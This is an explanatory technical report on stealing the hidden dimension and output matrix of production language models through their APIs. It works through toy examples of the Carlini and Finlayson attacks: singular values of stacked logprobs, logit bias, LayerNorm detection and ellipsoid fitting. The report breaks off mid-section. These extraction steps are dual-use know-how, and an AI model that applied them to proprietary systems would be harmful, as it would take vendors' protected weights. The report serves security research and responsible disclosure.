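# Stealing the final layer and hidden dimension of production language models

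## What a language model API returns and what the final layer does

Companies that sell access to large language models usually do so through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes text from a customer's program and sends text back. The model stays on the company's servers, and customers cannot see its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, or in most cases its size. Many of these services also return scores that show how probable the model made each of several candidate next words. Two papers from March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta), showed that customers can use these scores to work out the model's width. With more queries, they can also recover its last matrix of weights, up to an ambiguity that no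 number of queries can remove. Vendors have since restricted their APIs.

The method needs little more than linear algebra and one fact about how nearly all language models end.

### Why vendors hide the model

OpenAI gave the most quoted reasons for withholding model details when it released GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Google similarly withheld the size and architecture of PaLM-2.

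The GPT-4 report does not explain the two reasons where it gives them. Carlini and colleagues take the first to be financial, since these models cost a great deal to train, and the second to be about attacks, which get easier the more an attacker knows. Two years before GPT-4, *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) gave similar reasons for keeping models behind APIs: intellectual property; security, because someone who has the weights can more easily craft inputs that make the model err; and privacy, because weights can carry traces of the training data.

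### From prompt to logits

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens it can choose from at each step is its vocabulary size, *l*. LLaMA, Meta's family of models with public weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000.

The body of the network, in practice a transformer, processes the whole prompt and outputs a list of *h* numbers called the hidden vector. The length *h* is the hidden dimension, which papers also call the embedding size or width. The hidden vector must contain everything the network has computed about the next token. In the LLaMA models, *h* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, several times smaller than the vocabulary.

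The final layer uses an output matrix *W*, with one row per token and *h* columns, to turn the hidden vector into one score per token. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of that token's row by the matching entry of the hidden vector and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The full list of logits, *z*, is *W* times the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues call *W* the embedding projection matrix, and Finlayson and colleagues call it the softmax matrix. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, *W* has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, a little under 2% of the model's weights.

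The rest of the report uses an example model small enough to work through by hand. It has five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of 2, so *W* has five rows of two numbers. Suppose a prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2). Token D has the row (2, −1), so its logit is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. The table gives all five logits and the probabilities that the next step produces from them.

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
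|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 8.0% | −2.524 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 21.8% | −1.524 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 59.2% | −0.524 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 2.9% | −3.524 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | 8.0% | −2.524 |

### From logits to probabilities

Logits do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and dividing by the total:

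pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ))

In the toy model the five exponentials are 2.72, 7.39, 20.09, 1 and 2.72. They sum to 33.91, and C's share is 20.09 / 33.91, or 59.2%.

Adding the same constant *c* to every logit does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(*c*), and the factor cancels. For example, logits of 11, 12, 13, 10 and 11 give exactly the probabilities in the table. Anyone who sees only the probabilities therefore cannot tell whether a constant was added to the logits.

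Taking logarithms shows how much survives. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob, and the formula above gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₗ))

The subtracted term is the same for every token. In the toy model it is 3.524, so the last column of the table is the logit column minus 3.524. The logprobs therefore determine the logits except for one unknown number per prompt, and they preserve the differences between logits. For example, C is 1 higher than B in both columns. Finlayson and colleagues remove the unknown number by convention, subtracting the list's average from every entry. In the toy model, this gives the same five values for the logits and the logprobs: −0.4, 0.6, 1.6, −1.4 and −0.4.

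### What the API sends back

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the full logits. Few customers need a score for every token. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that vendors withhold the full list mostly because it is large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse, since full outputs help others train imitations of the model. APIs usually return top-k logprobs instead, which are the logprobs of the *k* most likely tokens at each position in the text. A top-2 API around the toy model would return only C at −0.524 and B at −1.524. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, gave five as the maximum *k*, but OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, now allows up to 20.

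Developers use logprobs mainly to decide when to distrust an answer. In OpenAI's tutorial, a model sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra, it answers "Art" with a logprob of −0.028, or 97% probability, and "Sports" comes second at 1.4%. A program can accept answers above some threshold and send the rest to a person. The tutorial also uses logprobs to decide when an autocomplete feature should suggest a word and to check whether a retrieved article contains enough information to answer a question. OpenAI warns that a high probability measures how certain the classification is, not whether it is correct.

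Google also offers logprobs for its Gemini models, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) suggests flagging an answer as ambiguous when the top two logprobs are close. In its example, the model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.021, while "Positive" has −4.822. The gap of 4.8 makes "Neutral" about 120 times as likely. The unknown constant cancels when one logprob is subtracted from another, so the gap is also the difference between the two logits. An ordinary confidence check therefore already uses part of the final layer's raw output.

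A second feature, logit bias, lets the customer choose tokens and a number to add to each one's logit before softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. Values near zero make a token slightly more or less likely, and the extremes ban it or force it. Carlini and colleagues list legitimate uses, including holding a model to a required format and imitating the effect of further training. In the toy model, adding a bias of 5 to token D changes the logits to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 1. D's probability rises from 2.9% to 82%. C's logit is unchanged, but its probability falls from 59% to 11% because the softmax denominator has grown. A top-2 API that previously left D out would now list it first.

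The software divides all the logits by the temperature before softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between them and makes the model favor high-scoring tokens more strongly. In the toy model, token C rises to 85% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 39% at 2. Temperature zero means greedy decoding, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit, here C. This makes output more repeatable, which developers want for tests and for tasks with one right answer. Under greedy decoding, the emitted token reveals which logit is largest, even if the API returns no logprobs.

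### Rank and singular values

In the toy model, A's logit is always the first entry of the hidden vector and B's is always the second. The other three logits are C = A + B, D = 2A − B and E = B − A. These relations depend only on *W*, so they hold for every prompt, and no prompt can produce the logits 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Only two of the five logits can vary independently, so the possible outputs form a plane in five-dimensional space. This plane is the model's output space, which Finlayson and colleagues call its image.

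The rank of a matrix counts such independent directions. Put the toy model's logits for the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) side by side as three columns:

| Token | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| E | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The third column equals the first plus twice the second, so the rank is 2, and more such columns would not raise it. For a real model the rank is at most *h*, because *W* has only *h* columns to combine. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes *W* as a tall, thin matrix that maps a small space into a large one, and attributes the whole weakness to the gap between *h* and *l*.

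Even a tiny rounding error can change a matrix's rank by making a dependent column look independent. Singular values are less sensitive to such errors. They are a list of numbers, computed from a matrix, that gives the strength of each independent direction from strongest to weakest. For the three columns above, they are 4.24, 2.83 and 0, so there are only two independent directions. If an API rounded the entries, the last value would be tiny instead of zero, but still clearly smaller than 2.83.

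Using logprobs instead of logits changes this only slightly. The unknown constant breaks the rule C = A + B because it appears twice on the right-hand side and once on the left. The toy model has two rules in which the constant cancels, D = 2A − B and C + E = 2B, and both hold for the logprobs in the first table as well as for the logits. Yang, Dai and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that shifting each output by its own constant changes the rank by at most one.

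### Where the idea came from

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how the final layer limits a model's quality. If *h* is much smaller than *l*, the model cannot produce some probability distributions, however well its other layers work. They called this limit the softmax bottleneck. They suspected that real language needs far more directions than the few hundred that models of the time had, and supported this with examples and experiments, though they conceded that it would be hard to prove. They proposed averaging several softmaxes, which lifts the limit on rank, and this improved the best published results on two standard test sets. The LLaMA figures above show that the gap between *h* and *l* persists in much newer models.

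Research on model stealing, which means reconstructing a model from its outputs, developed separately. By 2020 several groups could recover small networks almost exactly, but their techniques relied on numerical inputs that the attacker could change by tiny amounts and on one simple type of artificial neuron. Language models, however, take tokens as input and use other components.

The closest earlier work, by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, attacks a text classifier that consists of a public language model, such as Google's BERT, and a private final layer that sorts texts into two or three classes. The attacker runs the public part on their own computer and so knows the hidden vector for every input. The attacker then sends the same inputs to the API, subtracts the first class's logprob from the others to cancel the unknown constant, and solves the resulting linear equations for the private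 layer. For a BERT model with 768-dimensional hidden vectors, at most 1,536 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on every test input, provided the owner had left the public part unchanged. When the owner had trained it further, the attacker's hidden vectors were only approximate and agreement fell.

That condition rules out models like GPT-4, because outsiders cannot compute their hidden vectors. The classifier also lacks the bottleneck, because its last matrix maps 768 dimensions to only two or three classes, so its outputs cannot reveal the model's hidden dimension. The attacks in the 2024 papers don't need the hidden vectors because a language model's last matrix has more outputs than hidden dimensions.

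Carlini and colleagues are fourteen authors from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, OpenAI and McGill University, so two of the vendors with vulnerable APIs had staff on the paper. According to their accompanying post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they discovered the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of production models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, independently developed nearly the same approach. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a reason to publish, since they argue that malicious people would find the attack too. They treat the result as a vulnerability and warned the affected companies before publication. Finlayson and colleagues would rather vendors kept the scores available, because outsiders can use them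 to check which model an API is really serving.

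## Measuring the hidden dimension from full outputs

An attacker can easily learn a hidden model's width by collecting a few thousand outputs and counting the independent directions they contain. Carlini and colleagues first develop this method for a hypothetical API that returns every logit for every prompt. Their methods for real APIs rebuild the full logits, then measure the width in the same way.

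### Why the outputs contain the width

Send *n* different prompts to the model and write the outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*, with one row per token. Column *i* is *W* times the hidden vector for prompt *i*. Collect those hidden vectors as the columns of another matrix, *H*, which has *h* rows and *n* columns. Then

Q = W · H

The tester sees only *Q*. Carlini and colleagues prove that *Q* has rank at most *h*, and exactly *h* if *W* and *H* each have rank *h*.

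The upper limit holds because *W* has only *h* columns to combine, however many prompts the tester sends.

The rank of *Q* equals *h* if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*. In that case, the columns of *W* are linearly independent, so only the zero hidden vector gives all-zero logits. Since *H* has rank *h*, there are *h* prompts whose hidden vectors are linearly independent. If a linear combination of their outputs is zero, the same combination of their hidden vectors must also be zero, so all its coefficients are zero. The *h* outputs are therefore linearly independent, and the rank of *Q* is at least *h*. Since it cannot be more than *h*, it equals *h*.

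In the toy model, take three prompts with the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −1). The model returns these logits:

| Token | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The third column is the second minus the first, because (1, −1) is (2, 1) minus (1, 2). The singular values are 6, 4.24 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is 2. The tester can work this out from these fifteen numbers without seeing any entry of *W* or any hidden vector.

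The rank of clean outputs can't exceed *h*, whatever the model does before its last step, but it can be lower. If the three prompts had produced (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), which are multiples of one another, the rank would have been 1. The prompts should therefore be varied, which is why Carlini and colleagues generate them at random. They consider a rank below *h* very unlikely, because either all the hidden vectors would have to lie in a space with fewer than *h* dimensions, or the *h* columns of *W*, each with tens of thousands of entries, would have to be linearly dependent.

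Later measurements of open models mostly support them. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, computed the singular values of *W* for ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, after multiplying *W* by the learned weights of the normalization step just before it. The values decline smoothly, and the smallest 5% still have a mean square between 31% and 41% of the average. Only two Qwen models have any values close to zero.

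### Counting directions in rounded numbers

Real scores are rounded, so the tester has to use singular values instead of the exact rank. Suppose the API returned 0.01 instead of 0 for token C in the third column above. The exact rank of the table would be 3, but the singular values would be 6, 4.24 and 0.0035. The first is 1.4 times the second, and the second is 1,200 times the third.

Carlini and colleagues look for that kind of cliff. Their procedure is short:

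1. Generate *n* random prompts, where *n* is larger than the width could plausibly be.
2. Collect the full logits for each prompt and stack them into *Q*.
3. Compute the singular values of *Q* and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each value by the next one. The position of the largest ratio is the estimate of *h*.

Ratios between consecutive singular values indicate the width better than differences do. If the singular values were 1,000, 50, 40 and 0.01, the largest difference would be the 950 between the first two, which would suggest a width of 1. The largest ratio, 4,000, would fall after the third value, where the rounding error begins, giving the correct width of 3.

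The tester may send too few prompts because they don't know *h* beforehand. A matrix with *n* columns has at most *n* nonzero singular values, so with fewer than *h* prompts all of them are sizable and there is no sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues show this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The number of significant singular values equals the number of prompts up to 2,048, and further prompts don't increase it.

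Enough outputs have been collected once their rank stops rising. The algorithm from Finlayson and colleagues adds one output at a time and stops when the rank is 100 less than the number of outputs. For the final computation, they suggest collecting somewhat more than the minimum, for example 1,000 more outputs than the hidden dimension.

With logprobs, a tester needs to subtract each output's average before computing the rank, because the unknown constant in each output can raise the rank by one. In the toy model, the raw logprobs for the three prompts above have rank 3, so a tester who skipped this step would report a width of 3. Subtracting the averages brings the rank back to 2. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) likewise defines the width read from an API as the rank of the centred outputs.

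### Scores for slightly more than *h* tokens

The tester can also leave out most of the vocabulary. Dropping a token deletes one row of *Q* and the matching row of *W*, and the rank argument still holds as long as the remaining rows have rank *h*. In a real model, almost any large enough set of tokens meets this condition.

In the toy model, tokens A, B and C are enough. Their three rows have singular values 5.20, 1.73 and 0, and the zero again marks the width as 2. With A and B alone the singular values are 3 and 1.73. Nothing drops, and two rows would look much the same if the true width were 3 or 300. The tester therefore needs more than *h* tokens, just as they need more than *h* prompts. (With logprobs, centring uses up one more direction, so the minimum rises by one.)

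For a model with *h* = 4,096 and *l* = 32,000, such as the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, measuring the hidden dimension from full outputs takes at least 4,097 prompts with 32,000 scores each, or 131 million scores. Using only 4,097 tokens per prompt takes 16.8 million, about one-eighth as many. The reduction is roughly a factor of *l*/*h*, so it grows with the vocabulary. With the same *h* and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would be a factor of 24.

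This shortcut hardly matters for an API that sends all the logits at once, but it matters a great deal when the API returns five or twenty scores per request and the tester has to ask for the others in batches. Finlayson and colleagues therefore put the number of API calls for the width alone at a multiple of *h*² / *k*, where *k* is the number of logprobs per response, instead of *l* × *h* / *k* for the model's whole output space. The shortcut yields only the width, since the tester learns nothing about the rows of *W* for tokens they left out.

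### Tests on models of known width

To validate the method, Carlini and colleagues ran it on six models whose weights are public, so that they could check each answer:

| Model | Final normalization | True *h* | Measured *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
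| LLaMA 7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | RMSNorm | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six estimates are exact or off by one, and the sixth is off by eleven. Finlayson and colleagues tested smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024, using a different one-token prompt for each output. In every case the singular values dropped exactly at the true width.

These models were not large even by 2024 standards, and their sizes were already public. The tests show that the cliff in the singular values appears in trained networks, and in the right place across a sixteenfold range of widths. The method should carry over to newer models because it requires little of a model beyond a final linear layer. Finlayson and colleagues report that virtually all widely used language models still end with a normalization step followed by such a layer.

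### Counts that come out too high

If the API or the tester's own code garbles an output, that output no longer lies in the model's output space and adds a direction unrelated to *h*. If the toy API had returned 5 instead of 0 for token C in the third column, the singular values would be 8.11, 3.20 and 1.73. Without a sharp drop in these values, the tester would conclude that the width is at least 3.

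Each corrupted output can add one to the measured width. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of 504 bad outputs, which would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600. They offer this as a likely explanation for their odd reading from an OpenAI model. They suspected the reading partly because designers often choose powers of two. That is a reason to look again, but it isn't strong evidence by itself, because GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656.

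Collecting more outputs gives a better check. Once the tester has more outputs than the true hidden dimension, additional clean outputs don't change the measured dimension, but it keeps rising if bad outputs keep arriving.

### GPT-2 Small and weak directions

The method finds 757 hidden dimensions in GPT-2 Small, which has 768. Because the model's weights are public, Carlini and colleagues could investigate the difference by computing the singular values of its final hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts. In the default 16-bit number format, only 757 directions stood out. In 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but the weakest dozen or so had far smaller singular values than the others. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 Small technically has 768 dimensions but behaves like a 757-dimensional model, and that the attack had correctly measured its effective size.

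*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) also found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's *W* drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. Certain neurons in the last layer, which the paper calls entropy neurons, write almost exclusively into the directions with near-zero singular values. This lengthens the hidden vector with little direct effect on the logits. The final normalization then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident.

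To test this, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once letting the normalization's divisor change and once holding it constant. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons but not for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

Carlini and colleagues locate the weakness in the hidden vectors *H* of *Q* = *W* · *H*, and Stolfo and colleagues locate it in *W*. Weakness in either factor would be enough to lower the count. They may be describing the same thing, because Stolfo and colleagues multiply the normalization's learned weights into *W*, whereas Carlini and colleagues treat them as part of the hidden vector.

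GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, but something similar occurs in recent models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Xu found two near-zero singular values in the 8-billion-parameter model and three in the 1.7-billion one, and traced them to a few coordinates where the normalization's learned weight is close to zero. Xu did not try to measure the width from outputs, but if rounding hid the corresponding directions, the measured width would presumably be 4,094 instead of 4,096 for the larger model and 2,045 instead of 2,048 for the smaller one.

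In a closed model, the sign of this problem is a second, smaller drop in the singular values. If the scores are precise enough, a short run of small singular values should appear between the main drop and the rounding error, and the true width is the index where that run ends. An odd estimate such as 757 also suggests the problem, since every true width in the table is even.

### Rounded weights

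Vendors typically quantize large production models, rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Although rounding can hide weak directions, it did not hide the width of LLaMA 7B when Carlini and colleagues tested both levels. The 8-bit, 4-bit and usual 16-bit versions all gave the same width from the same number of prompts.

Their explanation is that quantization has little effect on the logits, which fits the general experience that it barely affects a model's quality. The rank argument suggests a further reason. Rounding the entries of *W* changes the matrix slightly, but it still has *h* columns, and each output is still that matrix times a list of *h* numbers. Even crude rounding of the weights would therefore leave the upper limit on the rank unchanged. Errors that enter after the final multiplication, however, can push an output out of the output space, and a vendor can add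 such noise deliberately. The result comes from only one model, but it matches what the algebra predicts.

### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The same outputs also show which kind of normalization the model applies just before *W*. The two common kinds, RMSNorm and LayerNorm, both rescale the hidden vector to a standard size. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Both then multiply each entry by a learned weight, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias to each entry.

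LayerNorm removes one dimension when it subtracts the average of a vector's entries, because the entries must then sum to zero and the last one is determined by the others. In a toy model with two hidden dimensions, LayerNorm turns practically every vector into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These lie on one line, so the outputs would have rank 1.

Adding a bias hides this loss of rank. With a bias of (1, 0), the two possible vectors become (2, −1) and (0, 1), which are independent, so the rank returns to 2. Carlini and colleagues found that every LayerNorm model they surveyed used a bias, which is why LayerNorm doesn't affect the ordinary measurement.

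But the difference between two outputs contains no bias. In the toy model, (2, −1) minus (0, 1) is (2, −2), which lies on the original line. The tester can therefore subtract one output from all the others and count again. The count falls from *h* to *h* − 1 with LayerNorm but stays at *h* with RMSNorm, which doesn't confine the hidden vectors to a smaller space. Xu gets the same numbers from the weights alone: 2,047 directions for Pythia-1.4B, 4,095 for Pythia-6.9B, and the full 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, which uses RMSNorm.

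In 32-bit arithmetic, this test worked every time for Carlini and colleagues. At lower precision, they had to subtract the average of all the outputs instead of a single output, and compute that average in the low-precision format before switching to 64 bits for the singular values. With these changes, the test classified GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA correctly and detected LayerNorm in two OpenAI models.

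None of the open RMSNorm models uses biases, so the test might have been detecting biases instead of the subtraction of the average. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues tested Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model with both RMSNorm and biases, whose architecture is public although its weights are not. Its count did not fall, so biases alone do not cause the drop.

The off-by-one readings in the table are harder to explain. In their post, Carlini and colleagues attribute Pythia-1.4B's 2,047 to its normalization. Their paper, however, argues that the bias restores the missing dimension, in which case the ordinary count should be 2,048. Pythia-6.9B also uses LayerNorm, and it measured 4,096. Each reading has a margin of ±1, so the table can't show which explanation is right, and a reading of 2,047 may mean a true width of 2,048.

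## Recovering the output matrix and the limits on recovery

The outputs used to find the width *h* also contain most of the information in the output matrix *W*. If each output covers the whole vocabulary, the tester can recover *W* multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix, which mixes its columns, without further queries. With much more computation, the tester can narrow this unknown matrix to a rotation or reflection, but can't determine *W* any further from the outputs.

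### Reading *W* from the decomposition

Singular values come from a factorization called the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the stacked outputs into three matrices:

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each column of *U* is a direction in the space of token scores, and the matching column of *V* gives the relative amount of that direction in each prompt's output. The tester keeps the *h* directions before the singular values drop sharply and discards the rest as rounding error.

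The columns of *V* have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so multiplying by *V* cancels Vᵀ and leaves Q · V = U · Σ. Since *Q* is also W · H, where *H* holds the unknown hidden vectors,

U · Σ = W · (H · V) = W · G

*H* has *h* rows and *n* columns, and *V* has *n* rows and *h* columns, so G = H · V is an *h*-by-*h* matrix. Carlini and colleagues use only this step to prove that the outputs give *W* up to multiplication by such a matrix. *G* is invertible if *W* and *H* have rank *h*, which measuring the width already requires.

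For the toy model and the three prompts with hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −1), the calculation gives:

| Token | True row of *W* | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2.45, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1.22, 2.12) |
| C | (1, 1) | (3.67, 2.12) |
| D | (2, −1) | (3.67, −2.12) |
| E | (−1, 1) | (−1.22, 2.12) |

Here *G* has the rows (2.45, 0) and (1.22, 2.12), but the tester sees only the right-hand column. The recovered rows preserve the relations between tokens, so the row for C is still A plus B, and D is still twice A minus B. But their lengths and angles are wrong. The true rows for A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, while the recovered ones have length 2.45 and meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The tester therefore can't yet tell which tokens the model treats as similar.

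Any *h* linearly independent outputs, placed side by side, equal *W* times the invertible matrix of their hidden vectors, so the SVD is optional. Carlini and colleagues prefer it because it can use more than *h* outputs, which improves numerical precision.

Logprobs also lose the average of each column of *W*. The tester subtracts each output's average, so the recovered columns average zero even if the true ones don't. This loss is harmless because adding the same row to every row of *W* only shifts all the logits by the same constant, which doesn't change the probabilities.

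### Measuring the error

Because *G* has mixed the columns of the recovered matrix, Carlini and colleagues align it with the true one before comparing entries. They use least squares to find the *h*-by-*h* matrix that brings the recovered matrix as close as possible to the true one. This splits into *h* separate problems, one per column of *W*, each with *l* equations and *h* unknowns. They then report the root mean square (RMS) of the remaining differences, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The check requires the true weights, so the team could run it on open models, but an outsider attacking a closed model could not.

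For comparison, the reported RMS difference between the true weights and those of a randomly initialized model is 0.02. The last column below is this baseline divided by each error.

| Model | RMS error | Baseline ÷ error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0004 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0006 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.00003 | 667 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00004 | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.00008 | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.00005 | 400 |

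Carlini and colleagues describe the baseline as 100 to 500 times the error. That roughly fits the Pythia and LLaMA models, but the ratios for the two GPT-2 models are well below that range. The errors are in the units of each model's weights, so a larger error may partly reflect larger weights.

Alignment could make the recovered matrix look more accurate than it is, because it lets the evaluator choose *h*² numbers. For LLaMA 7B, the evaluator chooses 16.8 million numbers to fit 131 million entries. A random matrix aligned the same way would account for about 13% of the variance in *W*, which would lower its RMS error by only about 7%. The recovered matrix has an error 250 times smaller than the baseline, so alignment can't explain the match.

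### What the outputs cannot settle

No method can determine the unknown matrix *G* from the model's outputs alone. Doubling the first column of the toy model's *W* changes D's row to (4, −1), and halving the first coordinate of every hidden vector changes (1, 2) to (0.5, 2). D's logit is still 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = 0. The other four logits are also unchanged, and the same holds for every prompt. The modified model therefore has a different output matrix but the same outputs.

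This is an ambiguity only if a real network could produce the halved coordinates. Carlini and colleagues first show that this is possible for a network without normalization. In a transformer, the hidden vector is a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. For any invertible matrix *S*, we can multiply the weights with which each layer writes to the sum by *S*, and the weights with which it reads from the sum by the inverse of *S*. Every layer then reads what it read before, and the final hidden vector is *S* times the old one. Multiplying *W* by the inverse of *S* restores the original logits.

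This argument fails for most choices of *S* when the model has normalization layers, because they divide by the vector's length. Halving the first coordinate of (1, 2) reduces the vector's length from 2.24 to 2.06, so the next layer would receive a differently scaled vector. The argument still holds if *S* is orthogonal, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two, because these preserve every length. Carlini and colleagues extend the proof to RMSNorm, where the learned weights need a further adjustment, and to LayerNorm, where the rotation must also be compatible with subtracting the average.

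A quarter turn illustrates the remaining ambiguity. It changes C's row from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and the hidden vector from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), but C's logit is still 3. According to Khilar, such a rotation leaves the entire distribution of outputs unchanged, so no statistic computed from logits can detect it, and recovery up to a rotation or reflection is the best possible from logits alone.

Knowing that a vendor quantized *W* might still make it possible to identify *W*, because each entry could then take only a few values. Carlini and colleagues point out that only one of the infinitely many candidates W · G would satisfy this constraint. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. This may not help in practice, because Finlayson and colleagues report that vendors generally don't quantize the output matrix even when they quantize the rest of the model.

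### Fitting an ellipsoid

The SVD leaves *h*² numbers undetermined, while the proof above requires only about half as many, *h*(*h* − 1)/2, to remain so. The final normalization supplies the missing information. It gives every hidden vector the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. Multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid, and the shape of that ellipsoid shows how *W* stretches space. (The normalization's learned weights count as part of *W* here.)

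The toy model has had no normalization so far. Suppose one now gives every hidden vector the length √5, so that (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, −1) are possible and (1, −1) is not. The logits of C and D for these three prompts are (3, 0), (3, 3) and (1, 5). An ellipse centered on zero has the equation

a·C² + b·C·D + c·D² = 1

The logits are known numbers, so each output gives a linear equation in *a*, *b* and *c*. The first is 9a = 1. Solving all three gives a = 1/9, b = −2/45 and c = 2/45, or

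5C² − 2CD + 2D² = 45

The hidden vector (−1, 2), which the fit did not use, gives C = 1 and D = −4, and these values satisfy the equation because 5 + 8 + 32 = 45. The tester scales the equation so that its right side is 1, arranges the coefficients as a 2-by-2 matrix, inverts it and divides by the squared length 5. The result gives the squared lengths of the rows for C and D, which are 2 and 5, and their dot product, which is 1. The tester can then work out the angle between the two rows. The remaining rows follow from the relations that the SVD already found. Only the orientation of the rows as a group remains unknown.

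For a real model, Carlini and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect the outputs and subtract the first one from all the others, so that the ellipsoid passes through the origin.
2. Use the SVD to find *h* and express each output as *h* coordinates.
3. Solve the linear equations for the ellipsoid's shape and center.
4. Factor the shape matrix into a matrix *M* and its transpose, a step called Cholesky decomposition.
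5. Multiply *U* by the inverse of *M*, which gives *W* up to an orthogonal matrix.

The center is also unknown because normalization layers can add a bias, which shifts the ellipsoid away from zero. The shape has *h*(*h* + 1)/2 unknown coefficients and the center has *h*. The fit needs one output for each unknown and one more as the reference for the first step, for a total of *h*(*h* + 1)/2 + *h* + 1. Solving *n* linear equations takes on the order of *n*³ steps, and here *n* is about *h*²/2, so the fit takes on the order of *h*⁶ steps. The table also gives the size of the equation system at eight bytes per number.

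| *h* | Outputs needed | Size of the equation system | Fitting time relative to *h* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,145 | 37 megabytes | 1 |
| 1,024 | 525,825 | 2.2 terabytes | 17 million |
| 4,096 | 8,394,753 | 560 terabytes | 69 billion |

Recovery up to an invertible matrix needs only about *h* outputs, so at a width of 4,096 the refinement needs about 2,000 times as many. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the refinement on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, and considered it prohibitive for large production models.

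### A better fit, and why it doesn't scale

In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues found that this procedure sometimes fails even on small models. The equations in step 3 can describe any quadric, a family of surfaces that includes both ellipsoids and saddle-like hyperboloids. If the outputs don't lie exactly on an ellipsoid, the best fit may be another quadric, and then the Cholesky step has no solution.

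Normalization layers add a small constant, ε, to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which makes their outputs slightly too short. With ε = 0.00001, an input vector whose entries have a mean square of 1 comes out about 0.0005% too short, and one with a mean square of 0.01 comes out about 0.05% too short. The hidden vectors therefore lie slightly inside the sphere, at varying depths.

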